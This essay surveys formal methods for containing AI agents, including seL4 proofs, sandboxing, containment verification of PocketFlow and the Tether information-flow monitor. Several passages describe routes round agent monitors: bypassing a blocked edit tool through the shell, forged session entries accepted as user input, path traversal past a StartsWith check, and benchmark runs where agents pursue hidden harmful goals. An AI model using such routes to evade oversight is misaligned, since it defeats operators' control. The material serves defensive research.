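Some components need more access than the theorems allow. Sewell and colleagues describe a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks and must not leak data between them. Its router is an untrusted copy of Linux with access to one network at a time, and the theorems guarantee that it stays confined without anyone examining Linux's code. But the small program that sets up the router can reach both networks, so engineers have to verify that program separately. They would also have to verify a program that updates the monitor's policy. If an AI maintained that updater, the AI could change the policy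 without violating any theorem about the agent's component.

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) makes the policy easier to update safely. It treats an access request as a message and the policy as a format, as in the gates described above. The validator accepts a request if and only if the policy permits it. The proof covers every policy in a small policy language, so an update changes bytes of data and requires no new proof. The design uses seL4 for isolation and lists nine assumptions, three of them about seL4's setup. Anyone who can write the policy bytes can loosen the policy, so those bytes belong in M.

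### What the proofs cost and assume

The integrity proof took much less effort than the correctness proof it relies on. Sewell and colleagues found no behaviour that broke integrity and did not have to change the kernel. An earlier proof had already exposed a few access violations in the specification, involving rights that made little sense, such as read-only access to a thread.

Some of a monitor's data may also need to stay secret. If the monitor signs approvals with a secret key, an agent that reads the key can forge approvals without changing the monitor. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the seL4 kernel can enforce limits on information flow, and *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes the work this required.

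| Proof about seL4 | Lines of proof | Labour | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness, for 8,500 lines of C | 200,000 | 11 person-years | Heiser |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 10,500 | About 10 person-months | Sewell and colleagues |
| Information flow | 27,756 | About 51 person-months | The 2015 survey |

The first row, which excludes work on reusable tools, works out to over 23 lines of proof per line of C. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines in total. Heiser thinks this effort makes sense only for software that many systems can reuse, and a kernel for isolating AI agents would qualify.

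Klein and colleagues still assumed that the hardware, boot code, handwritten assembly and cache management were correct. The proofs apply to one processor core and do not rule out leaks through timing. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the proof that the compiled code matches the C code for two processor architectures, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. On other architectures, the compiler must be trusted to translate the C code correctly.

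The assumption about devices may matter most for AI. Network cards and graphics processors can write to memory without a kernel call. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can restrict them, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration takes it into account. If an agent controls a graphics processor, the code that sets up the IOMMU is as important as the kernel, but the proofs don't cover that code.

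### Isolation by checking machine code

Software fault isolation, which Robert Wahbe and colleagues introduced in 1993, protects a monitor that shares an address space with an untrusted program. It adds instructions to the program that run before each write and force the address into the program's own region, or sandbox.

Suppose the sandbox runs from 0x00AB0000 to 0x00ABFFFF, and the program tries to write to 0x12345678:

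```
0x12345678 AND 0x0000FFFF = 0x00005678
0x00005678 OR  0x00AB0000 = 0x00AB5678
```

The AND keeps the last four hexadecimal digits and clears the rest, and the OR sets the first four to 00AB. The resulting address is always in the sandbox, so no masked write can reach M if M lies outside it. The write still happens, but in the program's own memory, where it can harm only the program.

This protection is useless if the program can jump over it. In machine code the write takes three steps:

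```
1.  r1 := r1 AND 0x0000FFFF
2.  r1 := r1 OR  0x00AB0000
3.  store r2 at address r1
```

A program could put an address in M into r1 and jump straight to step 3. On x86 processors it could also jump into the middle of an instruction, because instructions vary in length and the processor starts reading wherever the jump lands. For example, the bytes `B8 CD 80 00 00` load a number into a register. If the processor starts at the second byte, it reads `CD 80`, which on 32-bit Linux is a call to the operating system. A checker that reads the code only from the beginning would miss that call.

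Google's Native Client, a system for running machine code from websites in the Chrome browser, kept programs from jumping into the middle of an instruction or past a safety check by dividing code into 32-byte blocks. No instruction could cross a block boundary. Before jumping to a computed address, the program had to mask the address, which meant clearing its last five bits so that the jump landed at the start of a block. The mask and the jump had to be in the same block so that no computed jump could land between them and skip the mask. The program also had to be prevented from writing to its own code, because otherwise it could delete the masks.

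Native Client relied on a checker that read the machine code and rejected anything that broke these rules. In 2012, Greg Morrisett and colleagues built a verified replacement called RockSalt. They modelled part of the 32-bit x86 instruction set in the theorem prover Coq and proved that any program the checker accepts stays in its sandbox. On these processors, hardware segments confine the program's writes and masks confine its jumps, so the checker also rejects instructions that would change the segments. RockSalt was smaller and faster than Google's checker. It checks machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced the program, though the x86 model must still be trusted.

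WebAssembly, a low-level language that browsers run, makes sandboxing easier because its programs can refer to memory only as positions in their own block and can jump only to places the language allows. But a bug in the compiler that turns the program into machine code could omit a check. In 2022 Jay Bosamiya and colleagues presented two compilers that address this problem. vWasm has a machine-checked proof that every program it compiles stays in the sandbox. rWasm translates the program into Rust without using Rust's unsafe features, and relies on the Rust compiler for memory safety. vWasm's proof covers only isolation, so a compiled program could compute the wrong answer, but it couldn't alter the monitor.

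Any useful sandbox needs exits, functions that a program can call to open a file or send a message. These functions run outside the sandbox, and a faulty one could write to M on the program's behalf. Proofs about masks and jumps do not cover these functions, so each exit needs its own clause about what it may modify, just as each operation in the toy system does.

### Verified hypervisors

An agent that writes software usually needs a whole Linux system with compilers and other tools. A hypervisor can provide this by running Linux inside a virtual machine, while the monitor runs outside the virtual machine.

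seL4 can act as a hypervisor, and its proofs for the 64-bit Arm architecture now cover this use. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof in August 2026, after functional correctness and integrity. Barry (2026) explained one complication. The state of a virtual processor sits in physical registers, where it can remain after the real processor has switched to another virtual machine, and this required new proof techniques. These theorems state that the kernel's C code keeps its components apart, subject to the assumptions above. They say nothing about what Linux does inside its virtual machine, and don't need to. Each virtual machine also has a helper program that supports it, but this program runs without special privileges, so Heiser leaves it out of the trusted computing base.

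seL4's support for virtual machines on x86 processors is unverified. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a defect in this support, present since version 4.0.0, that let a program crash the kernel. Anyone buying a product "built on seL4" should ask which configuration it uses.

Cloud companies have begun to advertise proofs that their systems keep customers isolated from one another. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, a company called Neutrality says it is building Atoll, a cloud platform that extends seL4's proofs to commercial workloads on ordinary hardware. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that seL4's proofs covered only a single core. Cloud servers have many cores, so Atoll will need substantial new proofs. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a layer for servers with its Graviton5 processors. Amazon says it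 used formal verification to establish isolation between customers' virtual machines.

In 2021 Shih-Wei Li and colleagues split KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, into a small trusted part and a large untrusted part. They proved that the trusted part protects the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines on multicore Arm hardware, even if an attacker controls the rest of KVM. This approach is probably more practical for existing cloud systems because it doesn't require verifying all of Linux.

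### Does any proof rule out code injection?

All these theorems refer explicitly to the protected memory or permissions. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that a specification can protect a program from takeover without referring to either. He considers code injection, in which an attacker sends input that makes a program run the attacker's code. Attackers keep inventing new ways to do this, so a list of forbidden techniques would never be complete.

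Chlipala (2026), in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, avoids the list with an argument by contradiction:

1. Engineers have proved that a program meets its specification on every run.
2. The specification forbids at least one behaviour, BAD, that the programming language can express.
3. Suppose an attacker can inject arbitrary code. The attacker could then inject code that does BAD.
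4. That run would violate the specification, which contradicts the proof. So the attacker cannot inject arbitrary code.

His example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require correct sums, or only that every output be positive. Even the weaker requirement rules out code injection, because injected code could return zero. So an attacker can't inject code to enrol the server in a botnet, even though the specification doesn't mention botnets. seL4's makers rely on the same reasoning. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* states that the kernel implements the behaviour in its specification "and nothing more", and Heiser lists attacks that this excludes, from stack overflows to the reuse of fragments of the kernel's own code.

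The argument is valid, but step 3 assumes more than it seems to. Suppose the adding service consists of a large unverified calculator followed by a small verified filter that passes only positive numbers. The whole service provably outputs only positive numbers, but the proof doesn't rule out injecting code into the calculator, because the filter would stop the zero and so prevent the injected code from doing BAD. A proof about a whole system therefore rules out injection only into the parts that could break the specification. This limit is acceptable for containing an AI, because the agent runs arbitrary code anyway, and the monitor's theorem rules out injection into the monitor, where injected code could release a forbidden message.

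An attacker may also do harm without being able to run arbitrary code. Chlipala extends his argument to attacks that overwrite stored data, reasoning that either the data was unimportant or the attacker could use it to violate the specification. But "unimportant" here can only mean unimportant to the specification. If a payment gate's specification covers only the format of a payment, changing the payee from one valid account to another does not violate it. A weak specification is therefore enough to keep out arbitrary code, but it does not ensure that the program does what its owners want.

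The proofs also cover only attacks that their model represents. They don't cover RowHammer, direct writes to memory by devices, or faults in software that they assume is correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible kernel crash on ARMv7, one of the architectures with the most complete proofs, although Heiser writes that verification rules out such crashes. The fault was in cache maintenance operations, and Klein and colleagues had listed cache management among their assumptions.

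Chlipala acknowledges some of these limits. He notes that people have overlooked the requirement that secrets not leak through timing, and that nobody can prove in advance that a learned component won't surprise us. His argument covers a learned component only if the specification holds no matter what that component does. This excludes the common practice of restricting AI agents by telling them the rules.

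### Why the monitor cannot be a prompt

Operators often write an agent's limits into its prompt, for example "do not edit files outside this folder". Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested such rules against Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor, and found that they fail all of them:

- The agent can bypass the rule, because the model may simply not follow it.
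- Others can tamper with the rule. It reaches the model in the same stream of text as web pages and files, and text planted there can override it.
- Nobody can verify the rule, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can check in advance.

Training a model to prioritize some instructions over others partly meets the first criterion in their assessment but fails the other two. A check outside the model can meet all three.

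This assessment is part of a larger audit that treats coding agents as operating systems, since both manage files, processes and network connections. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks and looked for each one in current agents. Only 11 were present in essentially the same form, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. Li and colleagues reached most of the verdicts by analyzing documentation and design. They also tested 25 of the mechanisms in experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which changed two verdicts from "missing" to "present but poorly enforced".

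Some checks outside the model failed too. When the file-editing tool refused to write to a forbidden path, the agent could make the same change through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Anyone trying to prove the invariant for these agents would have found this, because the shell is one of the operations and its clause would have to read "may modify any file the user can modify". The agents' logs were outside M, in the terms of the integrity theorem, because an agent's own tools could modify the transcript of its session. All three products accepted a forged entry as a message from the user when they resumed the session.

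Li and colleagues also found that a monitor that is itself a language model receives text the agent controls, so the agent may be able to persuade it. Placing the check outside the agent's model does not help much if the same tricks can mislead both.

They rate ordinary sandboxes, such as containers, more favourably, as meeting all three criteria. For the third, they consider whether people can check the sandbox's *policy* in advance, whereas Anderson asked whether the *mechanism* was small enough to analyse completely. A container on Linux may have a clear ten-line policy, but the kernel that enforces it has millions of lines of code.

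## Can one proof cover every action an AI agent might choose?

A monitor outside the model can check each action before it takes effect, using only that action and the agent's earlier ones. This limits the rules the monitor can enforce, but it also makes a proof about the monitor manageable, because the proof can treat the AI as a source of arbitrary actions.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Many firewalls and reference monitors fit this description. He found that the rule must meet three requirements:

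- It judges each run by itself, because the monitor sees only one run.
- Once a partial run breaks the rule, no continuation repairs it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation through in the hope that a later step will put it right.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after finitely many steps. Otherwise there would be no moment at which the monitor should act.

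Any rule that meets all three is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce nothing else.

Such a monitor can be very small. Schneider's example enforces the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and after that it halts the program if it tries to send anything. The program must not be able to overwrite the monitor's stored state, the kind of protection seL4's integrity proof provides. The monitor must also recognise every way of sending a message, and Schneider warned that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

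This rule is meant to keep the file's contents from leaking, but it also blocks harmless messages. Whether a message leaks the file depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different. The monitor observes only one run, so it can't make that comparison and has to enforce a stricter rule that guarantees nothing leaks.

There are even some safety properties that the monitor can't enforce. One is "nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer", because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. The monitor could enforce a limit of ten program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps. An operator who wants an agent to report every hour has the same problem, since a halted agent can't send the report.

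### Holding actions back

Many monitors can do more than halt a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf.

Suppose a shop requires every run to consist of complete sales, each a payment followed by a delivery. After the payment alone, the run breaks the rule, and the delivery then repairs it, so this isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the program must either let the payment through, in which case the program may stop before the delivery, or halt the program, in which case no sale ever happens. A monitor that can suppress actions can hold the payment back while the program continues as if it had gone through. If the delivery follows, the monitor releases both. Otherwise it never releases the payment. Ligatti and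 colleagues compare this to the way databases handle transactions.

They proved that these monitors can enforce every reasonable "renewal property". An infinite run obeys such a property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can safely release the actions it has held. "Reasonable" means that a run with no actions obeys the property and that a program can decide whether any finite run does. Renewal properties include every safety property and some rules that require something good to happen, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

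Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by two standards. It is sound if everything it releases obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule. A monitor that blocks everything may be sound, but it is not transparent.

Holding actions back works when the agent's work can wait. For example, a monitor could collect an agent's edits to a codebase and publish them only once the tests pass. This approach doesn't work when the agent needs a real response from outside before it can continue. If the agent needs a reply to an email, the monitor has to let the email go out first and can't undo that after the reply arrives.

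### An AI that may return anything

Containment verification is a way to prove that a monitor enforces its policy on an AI agent. Moon and Varshney presented it in 2026 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. The method applies to the agentic framework, the ordinary software that calls the model, reads the action it chooses and carries it out.

The proof needs something to stand in for the AI. Moon and Varshney use a standard device from program verification called havoc. In the Dafny language, they declare a procedure that returns a value of type `Action` but has no body. Dafny has no information about how the procedure picks its result, so it accepts a claim about the framework only if the claim holds for every value of that type. In simplified form, the framework runs this loop:

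```
repeat:
    a := any value of type Action        (the AI)
    if the policy permits a in state s:
        carry out a and update s
    else:
        do nothing
```

Suppose there are two kinds of action, Read(path) and Call(tool). The action type contains a value for every possible path and every possible tool name, far too many to test. The proof has two cases for an arbitrary path. If the policy permits the path, reading it complies; if not, the framework does nothing, which also complies. The same argument works for tools.

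### From one step to every run

Moon and Varshney describe a framework as a transition system with sets of states, actions the AI can issue, and boundary events, plus a starting state and a relation that determines which events and next states can follow from each state and action. Every action must have at least one possible outcome in every state. When the framework rejects an action, the outcome is an event with no effect.

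The policy is a yes-or-no test on a single step, written Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state before the step, a is the AI's action, e is the boundary event and s′ is the state afterwards. Because the state can record earlier events, the policy can express Schneider's rule by requiring that e not be a message if s records a file read.

The proof uses two transition systems with the same actions. M is an abstract model, simple enough to prove safe directly, and I is a more detailed model of how the framework operates. Engineers define which states and events of M match which states and events of I. For example, I might record the agent's whole history while M records only the files it has read. They then prove three conditions:

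```
R1 (start)    The starting states of M and I match.

The step condition, R2, applies to every action a. Suppose state m of system M matches state i of system I. If system I can go from i to i′ on action a with event f, then system M can go from m to some state m′ on the same action with some event e, where m′ matches i′ and e matches f.

R3 (safety)   For every such pair of steps,
              if Π_M(m, a, e, m′) holds, then Π_I(i, a, f, i′) holds.
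```

The theorem assumes these conditions, and also that every step of M obeys its policy Π_M whatever actions the AI issues. It concludes that every step of I obeys Π_I, whatever AI chooses the actions. The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

1. Take any AI and any run of I that it produces. By R1, M and I start in matching states.
2. Suppose their states match after n steps, and I takes another step on action a. By R2, M can take a step on the same action, with a matching event, to a state that matches again.
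3. Repeating this builds a run of M with exactly the same actions as the run of I.
4. Every step of that run obeys Π_M, because M is safe for every sequence of actions.
5. By R3, every step of the original run obeys Π_I.

This argument represents the AI only by the actions it issues. The AI may choose at random or plan a thousand steps ahead, but each run contains one sequence of actions, and the theorem covers every sequence.

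None of the mathematics is new. The seL4 proofs also use refinement, and Moon and Varshney took the structure of their proof from IronFleet, a 2015 project that verified distributed systems. They applied this approach to an agentic framework, and believe they were the first to verify one this way.

The theorem guarantees soundness in Ligatti's sense, but not transparency. It is proved about I, which is a model, so the guarantee holds for the running system only if every external effect the agent can cause passes through the framework's actions and appears in I as a boundary event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity.

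### The PocketFlow experiment

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework for language-model agents that its developer describes as 100 lines long. A PocketFlow program is a graph in which each node does some work, such as reading a document, and then emits an action. The framework follows the edge labeled with that action to the next node.

The verified interface has four kinds of action. The proof establishes three invariants about what the framework records:

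- Every file the agent has read has a path under the configured workspace folder.
- Every tool it has called is on a list of permitted tools.
- The number of steps never exceeds a fixed limit.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs and repaired those that failed. Moon and Varshney ran this pipeline four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents for the model to draw on. Dafny accepted every final proof and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

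Dafny then compiled the verified version to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program recorded only permitted events. The guarantee applies to this compiled version, not to the original PocketFlow code.

This took far less labour than the 11 person-years spent proving the seL4 kernel correct, but PocketFlow is also far simpler. Moon and Varshney hope the method will prevent unauthorised network traffic, theft of model weights, irreversible payments and tampering with monitors. The three invariants don't directly cover any of these, and each would need suitable actions and its own policy. An interface with more kinds of action also has more cases to prove. Moon and Varshney say the real engineering test will be interfaces with dozens of kinds of action, in larger frameworks such as LangChain.

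The file-reading invariant shows how easily a specification gap can slip in. The published theorem expresses "under the workspace folder" with a test called `StartsWith`. Suppose this test only compares characters, as its name suggests, and the workspace folder is `/home/agent/work`. It would then accept this path:

```
/home/agent/work/../../../etc/passwd
```

Each `..` means "go up one folder", so the path leads to `/etc/passwd`, a system file outside the workspace. The theorem would still be true, because the path starts with the right characters. To block such paths, the framework would have to resolve each path, including any links in the workspace that point elsewhere, before testing it.

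### A safety condition that checked nothing

Moon and Varshney worried that a language model would write specifications that described the existing code instead of constraining it. In their standard setup, the model therefore derives the safety conditions from the framework's interface and a template of properties, without seeing the code. They call this an information barrier, and they compared results with and without it.

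Each specification also had to pass three gates before the final proof attempt:

- **Resolution:** Dafny must parse and type-check the specification within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity:** the pipeline strips the invariant down to almost nothing and empties the lemmas. Dafny must then reject the proof. If it still accepts, the specification demands too little.
- **Discrimination:** a language model puts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and Dafny must reject the result.

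A safety condition that checked nothing passed all three gates. The template had lists of tool calls and allowed tools, but the document-retrieval workflow instead had lists of documents read and allowed documents.

With the barrier, the model used the template's lists as stand-ins for the workflow's. "Every tool call is allowed" then meant "every document read is allowed", which is a useful condition. Without the barrier, the model could see that the workflow had no list of tool calls, so it specified that this list never changes. The list stayed empty on every run, and "every tool call on the list is allowed" was true only because the list had no calls. Dafny proved this condition, but the proof did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

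The gates did not catch this because they test whether Dafny detects damage to the proof, not whether each safety condition ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose adding a check that each condition applies to something in at least one reachable state. The document workflow would have failed this check because none of its reachable states contains a tool call. Until such a check exists, someone has to read the specification as well as the verifier's result.

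### Does the guarantee depend on the AI's capability?

According to the announcement of a seminar talk on Moon and Varshney's work, the proof applies whether the AI is "narrow, general, superintelligent, aligned, misaligned, or adversarial". This is true of the theorem because it covers every sequence of actions, but whether it holds for a running system depends on the assumptions that connect the theorem to that system.

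The theorem assumes that an unverified parser has already turned the language model's text into a value of type `Action`. In the abstract on the conference website, Moon and Varshney say the framework enforces the policy for "every possible AI output". Their paper makes the narrower, accurate claim that it does so for every typed action value. The theorem would not cover a malicious string that took over the parser, even though that string would be an AI output. A verified parser, such as one generated by EverParse, could reduce this risk.

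The rest of the trusted computing base includes the policy, the definitions of matching states and events, the code that passes actions to the framework, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. The model of the framework also leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults.

Moon and Varshney argue that these assumptions are about ordinary code and don't become less true as AI improves. They are right, but a more capable AI is more likely to find an assumption that was false all along. They mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain privileges they should not have. It existed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026.

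Effect exclusivity is the most demanding assumption. If an agent's code can open a network connection directly from Python, that connection bypasses the policy. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend putting a sandbox underneath the framework, though they class sandboxes as having only empirical support. That is fair for most sandboxes, but if the agent's code ran in its own seL4 component and only the framework could reach the network and files, the kernel's proofs would support much of what Moon and Varshney have to assume. Their experiment did not include this combination.

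Even if every effect passes through the interface, the policy may permit too much. An agent allowed to read files in its workspace and call an email tool could read a customer list and send it to a stranger without violating any of the three PocketFlow invariants. A more capable agent would probably find more harmful combinations of permitted actions. Schneider's rule would block the email to the stranger, but it would also block every other email after the agent had read a file.

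The guarantee is weakest when one of the actions is a general shell command. *Harness Engineering* (2026) studies the source code of eleven coding agents. The main loop of the simplest, Mini-SWE-Agent, passes each action to `subprocess.run()`, a Python function that starts another program. Engineers could verify this loop with havoc, but they would prove only that each action runs some command, and that command could delete a folder, upload a file, or download and start another program.

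Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning the agent can do whatever the shell can. A list of permitted programs doesn't help if it includes Python, because the agent can write any program and run it. Operators could permit only a few fixed commands, but coding agents are useful largely because they can run commands nobody planned for. For these agents, a proof about the framework can still limit the number of commands, but limits on what the commands do have to come from the system that runs them.

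## Can data flow be controlled when an agent runs arbitrary commands?

An operator who gives an agent a shell might try to limit it to a list of permitted commands. But whether a command does harm often depends on what ran before it. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, give the example of a company's inventory, stored in `data/servers.csv`. The agent may read this file for local checks and may upload status reports to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the machine. The agent proposes three commands, paraphrased here:

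```
1.  upload scratch/report.txt to api.github.com
2.  copy data/servers.csv over scratch/report.txt
3.  upload scratch/report.txt to api.github.com
```

Commands 1 and 3 are identical, but command 1 sends a harmless report and command 3 sends the inventory, so a list of permitted commands has to allow both or block both. Forbidding the copy doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may need local copies and can make them with dozens of other programs or a script it writes itself. The monitor has to base its decision on what the report contains when it is uploaded.

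### Labels and noninterference

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and moves the label along with the data. Denning described the mathematics in 1976. The labels have an order, where a ⊑ b means that b is at least as restrictive as a. Any two labels also have a join, a ⊔ b, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. In Tether, a label has two parts:

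```
confidentiality:   Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret
integrity:         Trusted ⊑ Untrusted
```

Suppose a program appends a web page labelled (Public, Untrusted) to an inventory labelled (Sensitive, Trusted). Neither label is above the other. Their join takes the more restrictive value in each part, so the combined file is labelled (Sensitive, Untrusted).

What people usually want from such labels is noninterference, which means that secret data has no influence on what outsiders see:

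```
for all starting states s and t:
    if s and t contain the same public data,
    then outsiders see the same outputs from s as from t
```

In the example, changing the inventory should change nothing that GitHub receives. A monitor can't check this because it would have to compare two runs, as Schneider's example showed. Labels only approximate noninterference, and they can both restrict harmless data and miss leaks. If a script reads the inventory and then writes today's date to a file, a monitor that can't track data inside the script has to label the date Sensitive. Now suppose a script reads one secret bit and writes to file A if the bit is 0 and to file B if it is 1. Only the file it writes to becomes Sensitive. The agent can still upload the other file, and which file that is reveals the bit. Sistla and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that Tether guarantees noninterference.

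### Running the command before allowing it

Tether's monitor keeps a label for every file and network address, a label for everything the agent has seen so far (its context), and a record of whether the agent has administrator rights. It describes the agent's behaviour with eleven abstract actions, each of which has a fixed effect on the labels. Simplified, four of them are:

```
read(file):          context     := context ⊔ label(file)
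write(file):         label(file) := label(file) ⊔ context
copy(src, dst):      label(dst)  := label(src) ⊔ label of dst's folder
upload(file, host):  no label changes
```

A read here means the agent sees the contents. A copy moves data between files without showing it to the agent, so the context label stays the same.

Nobody can reliably tell from the text of a shell command which of these actions it will perform. Tether finds out by running the command in a disposable environment:

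1. It puts a temporary layer over the file system. The command sees the real files, but its changes go into a scratch folder.
2. It traces the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, read it, write to it or connect to a network.
3. A proxy holds each outgoing network request.
4. Tether translates the trace into abstract actions. If a process writes to a file after reading no other files, Tether records a write. After one file it records a copy, and after several a concatenation.
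5. The monitor checks the actions against the policy. If it allows them, Tether commits the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards the layer and drops the requests.

A simplified policy for the inventory has one rule, which allows a file to be uploaded only if it is labeled Public. At the start, the inventory is labeled Sensitive and every other file is labeled Public.

| Command | Action Tether infers | Check | Label of the report afterwards | Result |
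|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Public ⊑ Public holds | Public | Forward the request |
| 2. Copy the inventory over it | copy(inventory, report) | No rule applies, so the default is to allow | Sensitive | Commit the new file |
| 3. Upload the report again | upload(report, GitHub) | Sensitive ⊑ Public fails | Sensitive | Drop the request |

The same rule works if the agent first copies the inventory through a temporary file, because each copy gets the same label. The agent can still upload a report copied from a public template.

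Like the monitors that Ligatti and colleagues studied, Tether holds actions back until it has determined whether they are acceptable. Both have difficulty with commands that need a reply from outside, so the proxy has to decide on each request based on the trace so far.

Tether's fuller policy checks the label on the agent's context as well as the file's, since the agent might type out what it has read. If the agent prints the inventory on its screen, its context becomes Sensitive, and none of the eleven actions lowers that label. From then on the agent can't upload anything to GitHub, including the public template. This makes permission to read the inventory "for local checks" less useful than it seems. The usual remedy is declassification, an action that lowers a label under stated conditions, such as a person's approval. Sistla and colleagues say it would be easy to add, but they left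 it out because their policy didn't need it.

### What is proved and what is only tested

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The definition they prove things about is also the code that runs. They proved four general facts about it, for any set of labels:

- Adding more permissive rules to a policy can't override a rule that denies an action.
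- If a policy requires another policy, it can't allow anything the other one denies.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- An action that the monitor denies leaves all the labels and privileges unchanged.

They also proved seven invariants of the 24-rule policy from their experiments, for every starting state and every finite sequence of actions that the policy allows. One is that an agent that starts without Secret data never receives any. The part about labels has a short proof by induction. The context's label starts at Sensitive or below. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can change it, and the policy allows these actions only if the incoming label is also Sensitive or below. The join of two such labels can't be higher than Sensitive, so the condition still holds after every step. The Lean theorem also shows that data labelled Secret at the start can't reach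 the agent under a lower label. Other invariants cover sending Sensitive data to outside hosts, changing protected system files, and gaining administrator rights after seeing untrusted data.

All of these theorems start from the abstract actions, so they don't cover the tracing that produces them. If Tether's tracing misses a copy, the report keeps its Public label, and the proved policy allows the upload. Linux has many ways to copy a file, so tracing is the most likely place for a failure. Sistla and colleagues tested it by generating random chains of file operations, carrying out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and comparing the resulting labels and decisions with the correct ones. They also had an AI agent look for ways around the monitor. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed the gaps it found. These tests are useful evidence, but the 0% figure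 comes from ten tasks and one attacking model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The trusted computing base includes the Linux kernel, the tracer, the file layer, the proxy, the code that infers actions, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on the kernel and escapes from the sandbox. This base is much larger than seL4's, and a flaw like Copy Fail could defeat the monitor without contradicting any of the theorems.

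### How Tether did on recorded agent runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering). In some runs the agent only did its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful goal. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a language-model monitor for Claude Code, both with its default rules and with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

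| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, given the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode, given the policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

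These figures cover only runs that were "in scope", meaning that every action ran in the foreground, could be traced, and had effects that Tether models. That leaves out several kinds of run:

- Runs that start background processes, because the tracing stops when the main command ends.
- Runs that use databases, because Tether doesn't track labels inside them.
- Runs whose harm lies in the meaning of what the agent wrote, such as malicious code in a file it was allowed to edit.
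- Runs that the researchers couldn't replay, for example because they depended on outside services that couldn't be imitated.

Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require interpreting the content, which no monitor of this kind can do. Tether can block background processes and databases outright, but that would also stop an honest agent from starting a test server. The comparison with Auto Mode is also biased towards Tether, because the runs were chosen to fit what Tether can observe.

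The false-positive rates are probably optimistic too. The researchers had a language model draft the policy, tried it on benchmark runs, and revised it until it kept its invariants without blocking too much harmless work. They also set labels and permitted hosts for each task from its description. An operator with new tasks would have to do this again, and might not do it as well. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files and 7 involved undeclared hosts, so an operator might want to hear about those. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search over the whole disk, which opens every file, including the secret ones, so Tether has to treat them as read by the agent.

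Even a 4.7% error rate, the combined figure for both benchmarks, produces many false alarms if attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that catches it will also block about 47 harmless runs.

### Policies that judge one request at a time

Cedar is a language from Amazon for writing access rules separately from the application they govern. Each policy permits or forbids an action by some user or program on some resource, possibly under conditions. Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) modelled the language in Lean and proved, among other things, that it never grants access by default and that the order of policies doesn't affect the decision. The version people run is written in Rust. Its developers compare it with the Lean model on large numbers of random inputs, so the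 link between the proofs and the running code depends on testing.

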